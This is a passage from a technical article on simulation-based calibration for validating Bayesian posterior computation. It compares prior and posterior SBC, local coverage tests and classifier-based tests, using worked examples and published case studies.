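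Their experiments used a normal model with two unknown means. When the program returned the prior, the log-likelihood showed a large discrepancy after a handful of simulations. When it ignored one of three data points, about 20 simulations were enough. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations because the posterior was nearly right. The likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error much sooner, but the tester must already suspect that point to choose this quantity.

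### SBC and the data-averaged posterior

SBC differs from an older test that checks whether the prior equals the data-averaged posterior (the average of the reported posteriors over all simulated datasets). Some recent papers still present SBC as a test of this equality, including *Approximate posterior recalibration* and *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025).

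One of Modrák and colleagues' counterexamples uses the single coin toss. The exact posterior density is 2θ after heads and 2(1 − θ) after tails. A program that swaps them is badly wrong, but the average of its two posteriors still equals the uniform prior. SBC detects the error easily, because 27% of the PIT values fall in the lowest tenth and another 27% in the highest. Talts and colleagues read this ∪ shape as a sign that the data-averaged posterior is narrower than the prior, but here the two are identical.

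The ranks can also be uniform when the data-averaged posterior differs from the prior. Suppose a program reports √F after tails and 1 − √(1 − F) after heads. The PIT densities again average to 1, so the ranks of θ are uniform. But the data-averaged posterior has density 0.58 at θ = ½, where the prior density is 1.

This distinction also explains why SBC can detect a program that reports a mixture of the prior and the exact posterior, contrary to a published claim, even though any such mixture has the right data-averaged posterior. In the coin example, the prior and the exact posterior would each pass SBC on their own, but an equal mixture puts 8% of the PIT values in each outer tenth instead of 10%, which SBC can detect with enough simulations.

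Modrák and colleagues doubt that running both tests adds much in practice, because most of the wrong posteriors that only the older test catches are contrived. If the test quantity depends only on the parameters, neither test catches a program that returns the prior.

### Choosing the quantity

The theorem guarantees that a revealing test quantity exists, but the tester still has to think of it. Sometimes a combination of parameters is enough. In another experiment with the two means, they had a correlation of 0.8 in the exact posterior, but the program drew them independently. Each mean passed because its own distribution was right. Their difference, however, had a standard deviation of 0.71 in the program's draws instead of 0.32. Ranking the difference revealed the fault, though ranking the log-likelihood did so sooner. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* notes that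 uniform ranks for its separate parameters do not establish that their joint posterior is calibrated.

The log-likelihood is not always so effective. Modrák and colleagues built a cancelling posterior for the two-mean model, much like the square-root program, for which the log-likelihood needed many more simulations than the absolute value of one mean. In a case from the Stan forum, a formula for four ordered proportions had an exponent off by one. The log-likelihood was slow to show the error, while the log density of the prior showed it within 400 simulations. In the model with 50 groups, Säilynoja and colleagues ranked the log-likelihood along with the three main parameters, and all four sets of ranks looked uniform.

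Checking more quantities raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks ten unrelated quantities at the 5% level, a correct program has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Correcting for this makes each test less sensitive. Modrák and colleagues report that in their experience the problem is milder, because quantities computed from the same inputs tend to deviate together. They also found it hard to come up with plausible mistakes that would pass the checks on both the individual parameters and the log-likelihood. This is reassuring about accidental bugs that affect many datasets, but less so about a sampler that fails on only a few, because its whole posterior is right in nearly every simulation.

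*Discriminative Calibration* (Yao and Domke, 2023) uses a classifier to learn the test statistic from the simulations. A tester can also divide the simulations by some feature of the data and check the ranks in each part. Modrák and colleagues find this impractical in general because each part has fewer simulations and there are more tests to correct for. They make an exception for a tester who is interested in only one kind of dataset and can discard the simulations that don't resemble it.

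## Posterior simulation-based calibration

SBC stays valid if the tester discards simulations that don't resemble the observed dataset, but this discards most of them. In the normal model, only about 2% of the measurements simulated from the prior fall within 0.1 of an observed 2.1. With hundreds of data points, practically no simulated dataset resembles the real one. A coarser rule, such as dropping fits that produce a sampler warning, discards fewer. In *Simulation based calibration checking workflow*, Modrák (2022) tests a model for counts from a mixture of two populations, and 30 of 100 fits produce a warning. The remaining ranks are valid because the rule depends on the simulated data and not on the true values, but the check then covers only datasets that do not trigger the warning.

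Posterior SBC tests calibration closer to the observed dataset by drawing the true values from the posterior for that dataset instead of from the prior. Säilynoja and colleagues proposed it in a 2025 preprint and published the journal version in 2026. Gelman had already described the motivation in a post on the challenges of SBC, where he pointed out that an analyst typically cares about calibration near the data and that simulations from a weak prior might miss that region.

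### The procedure

Let y_obs be the observed dataset.

1. Run the program on y_obs and collect N draws from the posterior it computes. Each draw θ′ serves as the true value in one round.
2. Simulate a new dataset y from the model, using θ′.
3. Run the program on y_obs and y together, and collect L draws.
4. Count how many of these draws are smaller than θ′.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every θ′, and test whether the N ranks are uniform.

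In the normal model, the exact posterior for an observed value of 2.1 is N(1.05, 1/2). Suppose step 1 gives θ′ = 1.60 and step 2 gives y = 0.90. The exact posterior for the two measurements has mean (2.1 + 0.90)/3 = 1.00 and variance 1/3. The PIT value for this round is the probability of a value below 1.60 under this posterior, which is 0.85.

### The posterior as the next prior

The proof that the ranks are uniform reuses the proof for prior SBC. Bayesian updating can proceed in stages, with the posterior from one batch of data serving as the prior for the next. In the example, we can treat N(1.05, 1/2) as the prior for the second measurement. Updating it on y = 0.90 gives a mean of (2 × 1.05 + 0.90)/3 = 1.00 and a variance of 1/3, the same result as before.

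Prior SBC works for any proper prior, so it also works for this one. If the new data depend on the old data only through θ, the two ways of writing the joint distribution are now

p(θ | y_obs) · p(y | θ) = p(y | y_obs) · p(θ | y, y_obs).

The left side describes steps 1 and 2. The right side shows that θ′ is a draw from the posterior given both datasets. In step 3, a correct program adds L more draws from that posterior, so θ′ is equally likely to take any rank among them.

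Posterior SBC takes its true values from the program under test, whereas in prior SBC a simple random number generator can usually draw them from the prior, so the tester can trust them. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that the tester doesn't need exact draws in posterior SBC, because a failure in either fit breaks the identity and makes the ranks non-uniform. This is usually right, but it has important exceptions, discussed below.

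### Why the refit must include the old data

Gelman had suggested a simpler procedure in his post that also draws θ′ from the posterior and simulates new data, but fits the model to the new data alone. He conceded that this procedure could not be expected to give the usual coverage. *Approximate posterior recalibration* later showed that, in the normal model with exact computation, the difference between θ′ and the refitted posterior mean, measured in posterior standard deviations, has mean 0.35y_obs and standard deviation 0.87, when it should have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

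With an observed value of 2.1 and a correct program, 27% of the true values would then fall in the top tenth of the refitted posterior and only 1% in the lowest tenth. This happens because the prior pulls the estimate towards 0 twice. The original posterior is centred on 1.05, halfway between 0 and the measurement, so the new measurements also centre on 1.05, and the refitted posteriors centre on about 0.52. Including the old data prevents this because the refit then starts from the same prior and data that produced θ′.

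The error matters if someone uses the ranks to correct the posterior. In this example, the correction would move the mean from 1.05 to 1.58 and reduce the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61, making an exact posterior wrong and overconfident. Statisticians at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had nevertheless reported good results with such a correction in a hierarchical model, which describes many groups and the population they come from. *Approximate posterior recalibration* conjectures that the correction worked because the data determine the population well when there are many groups, so drawing groups from the posterior is much like drawing them from the prior.

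*Posterior Simulation-Based Calibration*, from the documentation of the Python package Simuk, demonstrates the same point in practice. It applies posterior SBC to the eight-schools model, then deliberately breaks the procedure by keeping only one of the eight original observations in each refit. With 50 simulations, the resulting ranks clearly deviate from uniformity.

### A hierarchical model in two forms

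The first of three case studies reuses the model with 50 groups and five observations per group. Both the centred and non-centred forms of this model passed prior SBC. Group means have standard deviation τ, and observations within a group have standard deviation σ. In the centred form, the sampler works with each group mean directly, μⱼ ~ N(μ₀, τ²). In the non-centred form, it works with a standardised deviation zⱼ ~ N(0, 1) and computes μⱼ = μ₀ + τzⱼ.

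Säilynoja and colleagues generated two datasets, one with very different groups and little noise, the other with nearly equal groups and a lot of noise. They ran 500 rounds of posterior SBC for each combination of dataset and form.

| Observed dataset | Centred form | Non-centred form |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1.96, σ = 0.06 | Well calibrated | Miscalibrated for μ₀ and τ |
| τ = 0.06, σ = 1.96 | Miscalibrated for τ, which it overestimates | Within the limits, with a hint of overestimated τ |

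So which form is better depends on the data. Prior SBC missed this because such datasets are rare under the prior. The values 0.06 and 1.96 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the priors for both parameters, so a pair at least as extreme as the one in the bottom row occurs about once in 400 simulations.

We need to read these plots differently from prior SBC plots. In the bottom row, the cumulative curve for τ in the centred form dipped below zero on the left, which means there were too few low PIT values. In prior SBC, that would suggest that the program's draws were too low. Here the values being ranked also come from the sampler, so Säilynoja and colleagues read the dip as a sign that the original draws were too high, with too few small values of τ.

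Stan's warnings also flagged the problematic combinations, so an attentive analyst could have found them without posterior SBC. Säilynoja and colleagues give several reasons for running it anyway. A warning doesn't show which parameters are biased, in which direction or by how much. Some warnings are false alarms, and the widely used R̂ statistic, which compares several chains, can miss bias in a funnel even when the chains are very long. Some newer algorithms have no comparable diagnostics.

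### Hares and lynxes

The second case study shows the opposite pattern, where prior SBC raises an alarm that doesn't apply to the observed data. The data are the numbers of snowshoe hare and Canada lynx pelts collected by the Hudson Bay Company between 1900 and 1920. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the two populations change:

dH/dt = αH − βHL

dL/dt = −γL + δHL

Here H is the number of hares and L the number of lynxes. Hares multiply at rate α and lynxes die off at rate γ when the other species is absent. The HL terms represent encounters, which reduce the number of hares and increase the number of lynxes. The recorded pelt counts vary around the populations with log-normal noise.

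The priors were deliberately vague, and many simulated histories lacked the regular cycles of the real one. The sampler had severe convergence problems on some of these datasets. In 250 rounds of prior SBC, which took 6.5 hours, the ranks of the individual parameters looked fine, but the log-likelihood had too few PIT values between 0.5 and 1.

The original fit took 10 seconds and the 500 rounds of posterior SBC took 2.5 hours, so each round was about five times as fast as in prior SBC. Posterior SBC showed no problem with the log-likelihood or any parameter. Säilynoja and colleagues explain that the prior gave considerable weight to parameter combinations that cause trouble for the sampler but that the pelt counts rule out. An analyst could look for a better prior, but they consider this unnecessary if the computation already works for the posterior.

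This conclusion is right for someone who only wants to analyse this pelt data. A developer who wants the same code to work on other predator and prey data should still take the prior SBC result seriously. Säilynoja and colleagues make the same distinction, and expect posterior SBC to become the more popular check because far more people fit models than develop software for them.

### Amortised networks for decision-making data

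The third case study applies posterior SBC to amortised inference, where the check takes seconds instead of hours. Säilynoja and colleagues know of no earlier practical way to check an amortised inference network on an observed dataset. These networks also need checking more than established samplers do, because they are not guaranteed to perform well on real data that differ from their training simulations.

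Säilynoja and colleagues took two drift-diffusion models from earlier neuroscience research on how people make quick decisions about what they see. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person responds. Both models combine this process with recordings of brain activity, and in the second model the thresholds move closer together over time. The researchers trained a network for each model on simulated datasets of 50 to 150 observations and tested it with two real datasets from another study.

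| Network | Prior SBC | Posterior SBC, first dataset | Posterior SBC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Satisfactory | Minor problems | Within the limits |
| Second model | Satisfactory | Very poor for one parameter | Very poor for the same parameter |

The failure was in the parameter for the average time the brain takes to encode what the eye sees. A refit uses twice as many observations as the original fit, so Säilynoja and colleagues had also run prior SBC at both sample sizes, and the networks passed. The larger sample size alone therefore doesn't explain the failure.

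They conclude that the second model might need refinement, especially around the encoding time. But the ranks show only that the network's estimates for this parameter are inconsistent with one another near the real data. More training, or training on a wider range of simulations, might fix this without changing the model.

Posterior SBC adds the most in this case, because the network had passed prior SBC and produced no warnings of its own. The case studies do not establish how often posterior SBC misses a fault. Estimating that rate would require many datasets for which the correct posterior is known.

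### What the test conditions on

Posterior SBC keeps the observed dataset fixed, but it still averages over the simulated one. Let q(x | y, y_obs) be the probability that the PIT value is at most x, given both datasets. The test checks whether

∫ q(x | y, y_obs) p(y | y_obs) dy = x for every x between 0 and 1.

It is therefore much closer to an input-conditional check than prior SBC is, but it doesn't test the posterior for y_obs by itself.

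The average is more local when the data narrow down the parameters more. With only one measurement in the normal model, the gain in locality is small. The central 80% of new measurements runs from −0.52 to 2.62 when θ′ comes from the posterior, compared with −1.81 to 1.81 when it comes from the prior. The gain is much larger when the prior is wide and the data are informative, as with the pelts.

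Errors can still cancel within this smaller region. Suppose a program computes the original posterior correctly but makes the square-root error of the previous section in the refits, reporting √F when the new measurement is above 1.05 and 1 − √(1 − F) when it is below. Each case has probability one half, so the ranks of θ are again exactly uniform. Säilynoja and colleagues acknowledge that errors can cancel and that a problem confined to a small part of the posterior can escape detection. They expect both to matter less than in prior SBC because the region is smaller. They say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the posterior.

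The test also checks posteriors fitted to about twice as much data as the analyst has. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten tosses, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.13. If ten simulated tosses add six heads, the standard deviation falls to 0.10. Doubling the data can also change the shape of a posterior, so a sampler might have trouble with the original dataset but not with the larger one, or the reverse. A fault in only the original fit can still show up in the ranks, because it distorts the values of θ′, but the ranks do not indicate which fit is wrong.

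In the preprint, Säilynoja and colleagues suggested using only part of the data for the first posterior, so that the combined dataset is closer to the original size. The journal version turns this into a procedure that picks a new random subset in every round and runs both fits from scratch. With the coin, each round could take five of the real tosses, draw θ′ from the posterior given those tosses, simulate five more and refit to all ten. Using a subset also limits computing time for models with large matrices, where it can grow with the cube of the sample size, so that doubling the data makes a fit take eight times as long.

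This remedy is only partial. Each refit now uses the right number of tosses, but the true values come from a wider posterior based on half the data, so the test is less local. Also, no round includes the fit to all ten real tosses, which is the one the analyst will use.

The analyst also has to decide what "more data" means. In an election model the number of states is fixed, so the simulation should add observations within the existing states. In a clinical study, adding new patients may make more sense than adding measurements of existing ones. Simuk's example adds a second result for each of the eight schools. These choices produce different combined datasets, so they test the program on different posteriors.

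An overconfident program also draws the true values from too narrow a region. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (Picchini, 2026) addresses this problem by drawing them from a deliberately widened posterior. The tester sets the width with a number λ, and λ = 1 gives posterior SBC. To reduce computation, the method fits an approximation once for the chosen region and reuses it for all the simulated datasets. A larger λ covers more of the region that an overconfident program misses, but it brings back some of the averaging that posterior SBC was meant to reduce.

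### Errors that survive more data

Säilynoja and colleagues consider it "very unlikely" that a biased posterior would remain consistent after conditioning on more data. To test this claim, we can work out which programs pass. Write r(θ | y_obs) for the posterior that the program reports for the original data. The program passes for every possible test quantity if

r(θ | y, y_obs) ∝ r(θ | y_obs) · p(y | θ),

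which requires only that the second answer follow from the first by Bayes' rule. Posterior SBC is in this sense a test of coherence, the agreement of the program's probabilities with one another. Nothing in the condition requires the first answer to be right.

A wrong posterior can pass this check if it comes from the wrong prior. Suppose someone types a prior variance of 100 instead of 1. With a measurement of 2.1, the program reports N(2.08, 0.99) instead of N(1.05, 0.5). Its central 80% interval runs from 0.80 to 3.35, but under the intended model θ has only a 64% probability of lying there. When the program draws θ′ from N(2.08, 0.99) and refits to both measurements, it applies Bayes' rule correctly to its own prior. The ranks are therefore uniform for every test quantity, including the log-likelihood, so running more rounds won't reveal the error.

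Prior SBC can detect this mistake if the tester writes the simulator separately and uses the correct variance there, but the tester still has to choose the right quantity to rank. With such a wide prior, the reported posterior is nearly N(y, 1), and the true value differs from y by a standard normal amount. The ranks of θ are therefore so close to uniform that noticing the error would take hundreds of thousands of simulations. Ranking the log-likelihood helps little. Ranking sign(y) · θ reveals the mistake easily, because the true value is below the reported median in about 75% of the simulations with positive y.

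Posterior SBC has no separate source of true values, so it cannot detect a wrong prior. It can detect a wrong likelihood, but only if the tester writes separate code to simulate new data. If the program uses a noise variance of 10 and the simulator correctly uses 1, about 18% of the ranks fall in the lowest and highest tenths combined, instead of 20%. If both use 10, the ranks are uniform and the error goes undetected.

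Säilynoja and colleagues assume that the model code is correct and focus on algorithms that give biased results in finite time, so they don't study errors such as a mistyped prior. In their abstract, however, they describe the aim of SBC as validating both the algorithm and the model implementation. A tester who wants to check the implementation should also run prior SBC.

Algorithms can also make consistent errors. Suppose an instrument measures only the size of θ and not its sign, so y ~ N(|θ|, 1), and the prior is N(0, 1). The exact posterior has two equal halves, one positive and one negative, but a sampler that always starts on the positive side may never reach the other half. In prior SBC, half of the true values are negative and rank below every draw. In posterior SBC, all the true values are positive because they come from the same sampler. The draws from the refits are positive too,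 and the ranks are uniform because the algorithm behaves exactly like a correct program whose prior excludes negative values.

This is a realistic concern. The posterior for the pelts had two separate regions, a narrow one with most of the probability and a wide one with very little. Chains started at random points sometimes got stuck in the wide region, so Säilynoja and colleagues used a fast approximation to start them in the narrow one. This is sensible if the wide region has as little probability as they estimate. But if the chains never visit the wide region in either fit, passing posterior SBC cannot confirm that estimate.

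Säilynoja and colleagues also mention a published case in which numerical error in solving differential equations distorted a posterior. They expect posterior SBC to detect such errors, because the distortion is unlikely to be consistent with updating. It could do so if the tester simulates the new data with a more accurate solver. If the same inaccurate solver generates the data, the program is doing correct inference for a slightly different model, and the solver's error alone will not make the ranks uneven.

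A program that always returns the prior is easier to catch. It draws θ′ from N(0, 1), ignores both measurements and returns more draws from N(0, 1), so the ranks of θ are uniform. But it doesn't satisfy the condition above, so some test quantity must reveal it. As in prior SBC, the log-likelihood of the new measurement does, because that measurement fits θ′ better than it fits a fresh draw about 70% of the time. If the tester ranks the log-likelihood of both measurements together, the figure falls to about 55%, because the old measurement is unrelated to θ′ in this program and only adds noise.

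Many errors fall between these extremes and change with more data, but not enough to be obvious. The table compares the two checks on programs we can analyse exactly in the normal model, with an observed value of 2.1 for posterior SBC. Each cell gives the share of ranks of θ in the lowest and highest tenths.

| Error in the program | Prior SBC | Posterior SBC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean always 0.3 too high | 20% and 4% | 13% and 7% |
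| Variance always half of the correct value | 18% and 18% | 13% and 13% |
| Prior variance of 100 instead of 1 | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% |
| Returns the prior | 10% and 10% | 10% and 10% |

In the top row, the raised mean affects both θ′ and the refitted draws, so much of the error cancels in the comparison. Detecting it takes about six times as many simulations with posterior SBC as with prior SBC. The ranks depend on how the error changes as data are added. If it shrinks from 0.3 in the original fit to 0.2 in the refit, it disappears from the ranks, because a program with a prior mean of 0.6 instead of 0 would make exactly these errors. If it shrinks from 0.3 to 0, θ′ is too high compared with the refitted draws, and the slope of the histogram reverses, with 5% of ranks in the lowest tenth and 17% in the highest. This is how the centred form could overestimate τ and still produce a dip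 on the left of the curve.

The claim that consistent errors are very unlikely is plausible for the kind of fault that motivated the method, because a funnel changes shape as data accumulate and there is no reason to expect a sampler's errors on it to follow Bayes' rule. The claim is much less plausible for a wrong prior, a region that the sampler never visits or a faulty solver used in both fits, because these cause the same mistake in every fit.

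### Misspecified models and posterior predictive checks

The derivation doesn't assume that the observed data came from the model. The journal version of the paper adds that the identity holds even if the model is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't describe the process that produced the data. Säilynoja and colleagues present this as an advantage because an analyst can check the computation before deciding whether the model is adequate. It also means that passing the test is no evidence that the model describes the real process.

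For example, suppose the measurement in the normal model is 50. Under the model, measurements have mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so 50 is practically impossible and something must be wrong with the model or the instrument. The exact posterior is N(25, 1/2). A correct program draws θ′ from it, simulates a measurement near 25, refits to both measurements and produces uniform ranks, so it passes posterior SBC just as it would with a measurement of 2.1.

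A posterior predictive check would expose the problem. It is easy to confuse with posterior simulation-based calibration because both draw parameters from the posterior and simulate new data, but a posterior predictive check then compares the simulated data with the observed data. Here the simulated measurements have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so the observed 50 is about 20 standard deviations away.

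| | Posterior SBC | Posterior predictive check |
|---|---|---|
| Draws parameters from | The posterior for the observed data | The posterior for the observed data |
| Refits the model | Yes, to observed and simulated data together | No |
| Compares | The original draw with the refitted draws | The simulated data with the observed data |
| Tests | The computation | The fit of the model |

*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) discusses both posterior SBC and posterior predictive checks as model checking, which it defines as investigating whether the model is compatible with the observed data. That definition suits predictive checks better than posterior SBC, although the paper's description of posterior SBC correctly refers to the implementation and the algorithm. Modrák and colleagues state that SBC gives no information about a mismatch between the model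 and the process behind the real data. They recommend combining it with posterior predictive checks or an analysis of the residuals.

Predictive checks can make a model look better than it should, because they use the observed data twice, once to fit the model and once to judge it. In the normal model, a measurement of 4.2 is almost three standard deviations from the prior predictive mean but only 1.7 from the posterior predictive mean, because the posterior has moved towards the measurement. Säilynoja and colleagues still expect such checks to be part of the workflow.

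With amortised inference, computational errors are harder to separate from misspecification. An exact program handles a measurement of 50 as well as any other, but if a network was trained on simulations from this model, they almost certainly included no value above 10. Its answer may be badly wrong, and since the real measurement is part of every refit, posterior SBC has a good chance of exposing the fault. A failure may then be an indirect sign that the model doesn't fit the data. But the network may also handle the unusual data correctly and pass, even though the model is just as wrong.

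## Tests trained on simulations and applied to one observation

A tester with a simulator can also check one observation by using many simulated datasets to learn how a program's error depends on the data. Prior SBC discards this information when it pools the ranks. If the tester keeps each rank with its dataset, a regression or classifier trained on these pairs can estimate the error for any dataset, including the observed one, whose true parameter value is unknown. This takes thousands of posteriors, so it is most practical for amortised networks. *GenSBI* (2026), a software library for such networks, includes a test of this kind alongside SBC.

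### The local coverage test

For a dataset y, let c_α(y) be the probability that the PIT value is below α. Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, prove that the reported posterior of a single parameter is right at y if and only if c_α(y) = α for every α between 0 and 1. To measure c_α(y) directly, we would need many true values for the same dataset, but a simulator almost never produces the same dataset twice. Their local coverage test assumes that c_α(y) changes smoothly with y, so that similar datasets can stand in for it:

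1. Simulate n true values and datasets from the model, and compute the PIT value for each.
2. For each level α in a grid G, record a 1 if the PIT value is below α and a 0 otherwise.
3. Regress these zeros and ones on the dataset, using any regression method. The fitted value ĉ_α(y) estimates c_α(y).
4. At the observed dataset, average the squared errors over the grid:

T(y_obs) = (1/|G|) Σ (ĉ_α(y_obs) − α)²

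We can try this on the square-root program, whose errors at positive and negative measurements cancel exactly in prior SBC. Suppose the observed measurement is 2.1, the tester runs 5,000 simulations, and the regression simply averages over the 100 simulated measurements nearest to 2.1. These all lie within about 0.11 of it. At positive measurements, this program puts a share α² of the PIT values below α, so typical counts are:

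| α | PIT values below α, out of 100 | Expected if the posterior is right | ĉ_α − α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 25 | −0.19 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 50 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 75 | −0.19 |

T is then (0.19² + 0.25² + 0.19²)/3 = 0.045.

To judge whether 0.045 is large, the tester simulates T for a correct program. A correct program's PIT values are uniform for every dataset, so the tester keeps the 5,000 datasets, replaces their PIT values with uniform random numbers, repeats the regression and recomputes T. The tester does this many times, and the p-value is the share of simulated values that exceed the observed one. In this example, T averages about 0.002 for a correct program and exceeds 0.006 only about 5% of the time, so the program being tested clearly fails.

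The signs of the differences show the direction of the error. Too few PIT values are low, so the reported posterior is too low at 2.1. Zhao and colleagues plot ĉ_α against α to show such errors at any chosen dataset. The fitted regressions apply to every new observation, but a tester who checks many observations must correct for multiple testing.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that the pooled PIT values are uniform whenever a program reports the exact posterior given only some function of the data, which accounts for several failures of prior SBC. The function can be a constant, as in the program that returns the prior, or drop the last data point of each group. In their example, an outcome has mean X₁ + X₂, the two variables have a correlation of 0.8, and a model uses only X₁. The ordinary histogram for 200 test points looked uniform for this model, but the average of T over the test points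 gave a p-value of 0.004, compared with 0.894 for a model that used both variables. The local tests found no error near the line X₂ = 0.8X₁, where leaving out X₂ makes no difference to the predicted mean, and clear errors further away.

In another of their experiments, a neural network estimated the rotation angle of simulated galaxies from images of 20 by 20 pixels. About 90% of the galaxies were nearly round, and the other 10% were elongated. The version of the network with the lowest loss failed the averaged test (p < 0.001). The local tests showed that it fitted the round galaxies well but not the elongated ones.

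Squared errors are never negative, so averaging T over the datasets prevents errors from cancelling, but it gives only one result for all the datasets. The same is true of the kernel test in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya, 2024). *CoLT* (Chen and Bansal, 2025) also tests all datasets together, but it trains a function to find the parameter values where each dataset's reported posterior is most wrong.

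The local coverage test checks one parameter at a time, so it can miss errors in how parameters vary together. For several parameters, Zhao and colleagues suggest replacing the PIT value with the total reported probability of all parameter values that have a higher reported density than the true one. This quantity is uniform at y if the posterior is right, but it can also be uniform if the posterior is wrong. Suppose the exact posterior is a standard normal distribution folded onto the positive numbers, and the program reports the ordinary standard normal. The reported density depends only on the distance from zero, which has the same distribution in both cases, so the reported posterior passes the test even though half of its probability is on impossible negative values.

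### The local classifier test

*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) handles all the parameters at once by training a classifier. For each simulated dataset y, the tester has the true parameter value that produced it and draws a second value from the program's posterior. The classifier takes y and one of these values, θ, and estimates the probability d(θ, y) that θ is the true value rather than the program's draw.

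Let p(θ | y) be the exact posterior and r(θ | y) the reported one. Both kinds of pair contain the same datasets, so the probability of the dataset cancels, and the best possible classifier gives

d(θ, y) = p(θ | y) / (p(θ | y) + r(θ | y)).

This equals ½ for every θ if the two posteriors agree at y. At the observed dataset, the tester draws M values θ₁, …, θ_M from the reported posterior and computes

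t = (1/M) Σ (d(θᵢ, y_obs) − ½)².

By the theorem, if the classifier is optimal and M goes to infinity, t = 0 if and only if the reported posterior is exactly right at y_obs. The test needs no draws from the exact posterior at y_obs, which makes it usable on real data.

Accuracy, the share of values that the classifier labels correctly, is an alternative, but measuring it properly at y_obs would require true values for that dataset as well as the program's draws. Accuracy should be 50% if the posteriors agree, but on the program's draws alone it can be 50% even when the posterior is wrong. For example, the square-root program's reported median at 2.1 is 0.57, and the optimal classifier labels values below the median as the program's and values above it as true. It therefore labels exactly half of the program's draws correctly, as it would by guessing. The squared error does detect the fault,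 because d ranges from 0 to ⅔ over these draws and t is 0.034.

The test can also detect a region that a sampler never draws from. In the earlier example of an instrument that measures only the size of θ, the sampler returned only positive values and passed posterior SBC. For positive θ, its reported density is twice the exact one, so d = ⅓ for every draw and t = (⅓ − ½)² = 0.028.

With a real classifier, t is never exactly zero. The tester therefore shuffles the labels, retrains the classifier and recomputes t many times to learn how large t gets by chance. A faster version exists for normalizing flows, which are networks that turn standard normal draws into posterior draws. The tester runs the network backwards on the true values and trains the classifier to tell the results from standard normal draws. In this version, the tester can train the classifiers for the chance distribution in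 advance and reuse them for other networks on the same problem.

### How well the classifier test works

Linhart and colleagues compared these tests on standard benchmark problems with an oracle test that used samples from the true posterior. On Two Moons, which has two parameters and two data values, they tested a network trained on 1,000 simulations. The version for normalizing flows reached full power with 2,000 further simulations, while the oracle and a local coverage test based on plausibility needed 5,000. On SLCP, which has five parameters and eight data values, both versions of the classifier test reached full power but the coverage test never did. The false alarm rate of every test stayed near the intended 5%. With 5,000 simulations, computing t for SLCP took about 2 to 6 seconds, compared with about 280 seconds for the coverage statistic.

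A neuroscience example shows what the local test can add to prior SBC. A network learned from 50,000 simulations to estimate the four parameters of a simulator that produces series of 1,024 values resembling brain signals. The ranks of the individual parameters showed no problem. An averaged coverage test on all four parameters together detected a problem but could not show which observations it affected. Linhart and colleagues then applied the local test to nine simulated observations that differed only in a gain parameter, which ranged from −20 to 20. The error was smallest near zero and grew towards both ends of the prior's range.

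The results are less reassuring when the network is already fairly good. On SLCP, the oracle rejected the posterior at least 90% of the time for every amount of training, but the local tests rejected it less often as training increased. Linhart and colleagues also compared the local and oracle statistics across 100 observations. For SLCP networks trained on 10,000 or 100,000 simulations, they found no significant correlation, so the local statistic was a poor guide to which of these posteriors were worst. For Two Moons networks trained on 10,000 simulations, the correlation was highly significant.

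The theorem does not cover these failures because it requires an optimal classifier, and no classifier trained on finite data is exactly optimal. If a classifier learned nothing, it would output ½ everywhere and the test would pass every posterior. Linhart and colleagues advise cross-validating the classifier and checking that its probabilities are calibrated, because t depends directly on those probabilities.

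In *MIRA*, Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues (2026) give a harder case with 50 parameters. The true posterior was a Laplace distribution, which has heavy tails, and the reported one was a normal distribution with the same means and variances. The classifier statistic was 0.066 ± 0.071, close to its value for a correct posterior. Their new score, which averages over datasets, was 0.646 ± 0.025, which they count as a detection. But a correct posterior would score about 0.667, which is within the stated uncertainty, so the comparison is better evidence that the classifier misses the error than that the new score detects it.

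### Observations unlike anything simulated

Both local tests use simulated datasets similar to the observation to estimate the error there. The faster the error changes with the data, the more similar those datasets must be. At a measurement of 0.001, about half of the nearest simulated measurements are negative, so the square-root program's errors cancel in the regression and the local coverage test detects no error.

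The problem is much worse if no simulated dataset resembles the real one. Suppose the real measurement is 50. The 100 nearest of the 5,000 simulated measurements are then the 100 largest, from about 2.9 to a little over 5. A network that is right in that range and badly wrong at 50 passes the local coverage test. The p-value does not reflect the error at 50, because the chance distribution comes from the same 100 neighbours. A classifier also has to extrapolate, and its training does not determine its output at 50. The tests are therefore weakest on unfamiliar data, where, as Dax and colleagues warn, the posterior network is also likely to be inaccurate.

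Applying such a test to real data doesn't remove this weakness. *Panchromatic characterization of the Y0 brown dwarf WISEP J173835.52+273258.9 using JWST/MIRI* (2025) computes the classifier test's p-value for a real spectrum and two simulated ones. The p-value for the real spectrum is informative only if the simulated training set includes spectra similar to it. Posterior SBC has an advantage because every refit includes the real data.

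Simulating more data near the observation can make even a correct program fail the check. This happens if the tester draws the true values from the posterior and fits only the new data, as in Gelman's simpler alternative to posterior SBC. Picchini avoids the problem by treating a widened version of the posterior as a new prior and fitting a new approximation under that prior. The check is then valid for the new approximation, but it doesn't directly test the one that produced the original posterior.

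### When the likelihood can be computed

Dax and colleagues find that almost all the available checks are necessary but not sufficient for accurate inference, and they recommend combining several. Classifier tests, calibration tests and posterior predictive checks are nearly always possible. If the likelihood can be computed, they also recommend importance sampling, which works at the real observation and needs no simulated neighbours. Each draw θᵢ from the reported posterior gets the weight

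wᵢ = p(y_obs | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / r(θᵢ | y_obs),

which is the likelihood times the prior, divided by the reported density. If the reported posterior is right, all the weights are equal. Otherwise the weights correct the draws, at the price of a smaller effective sample size:

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

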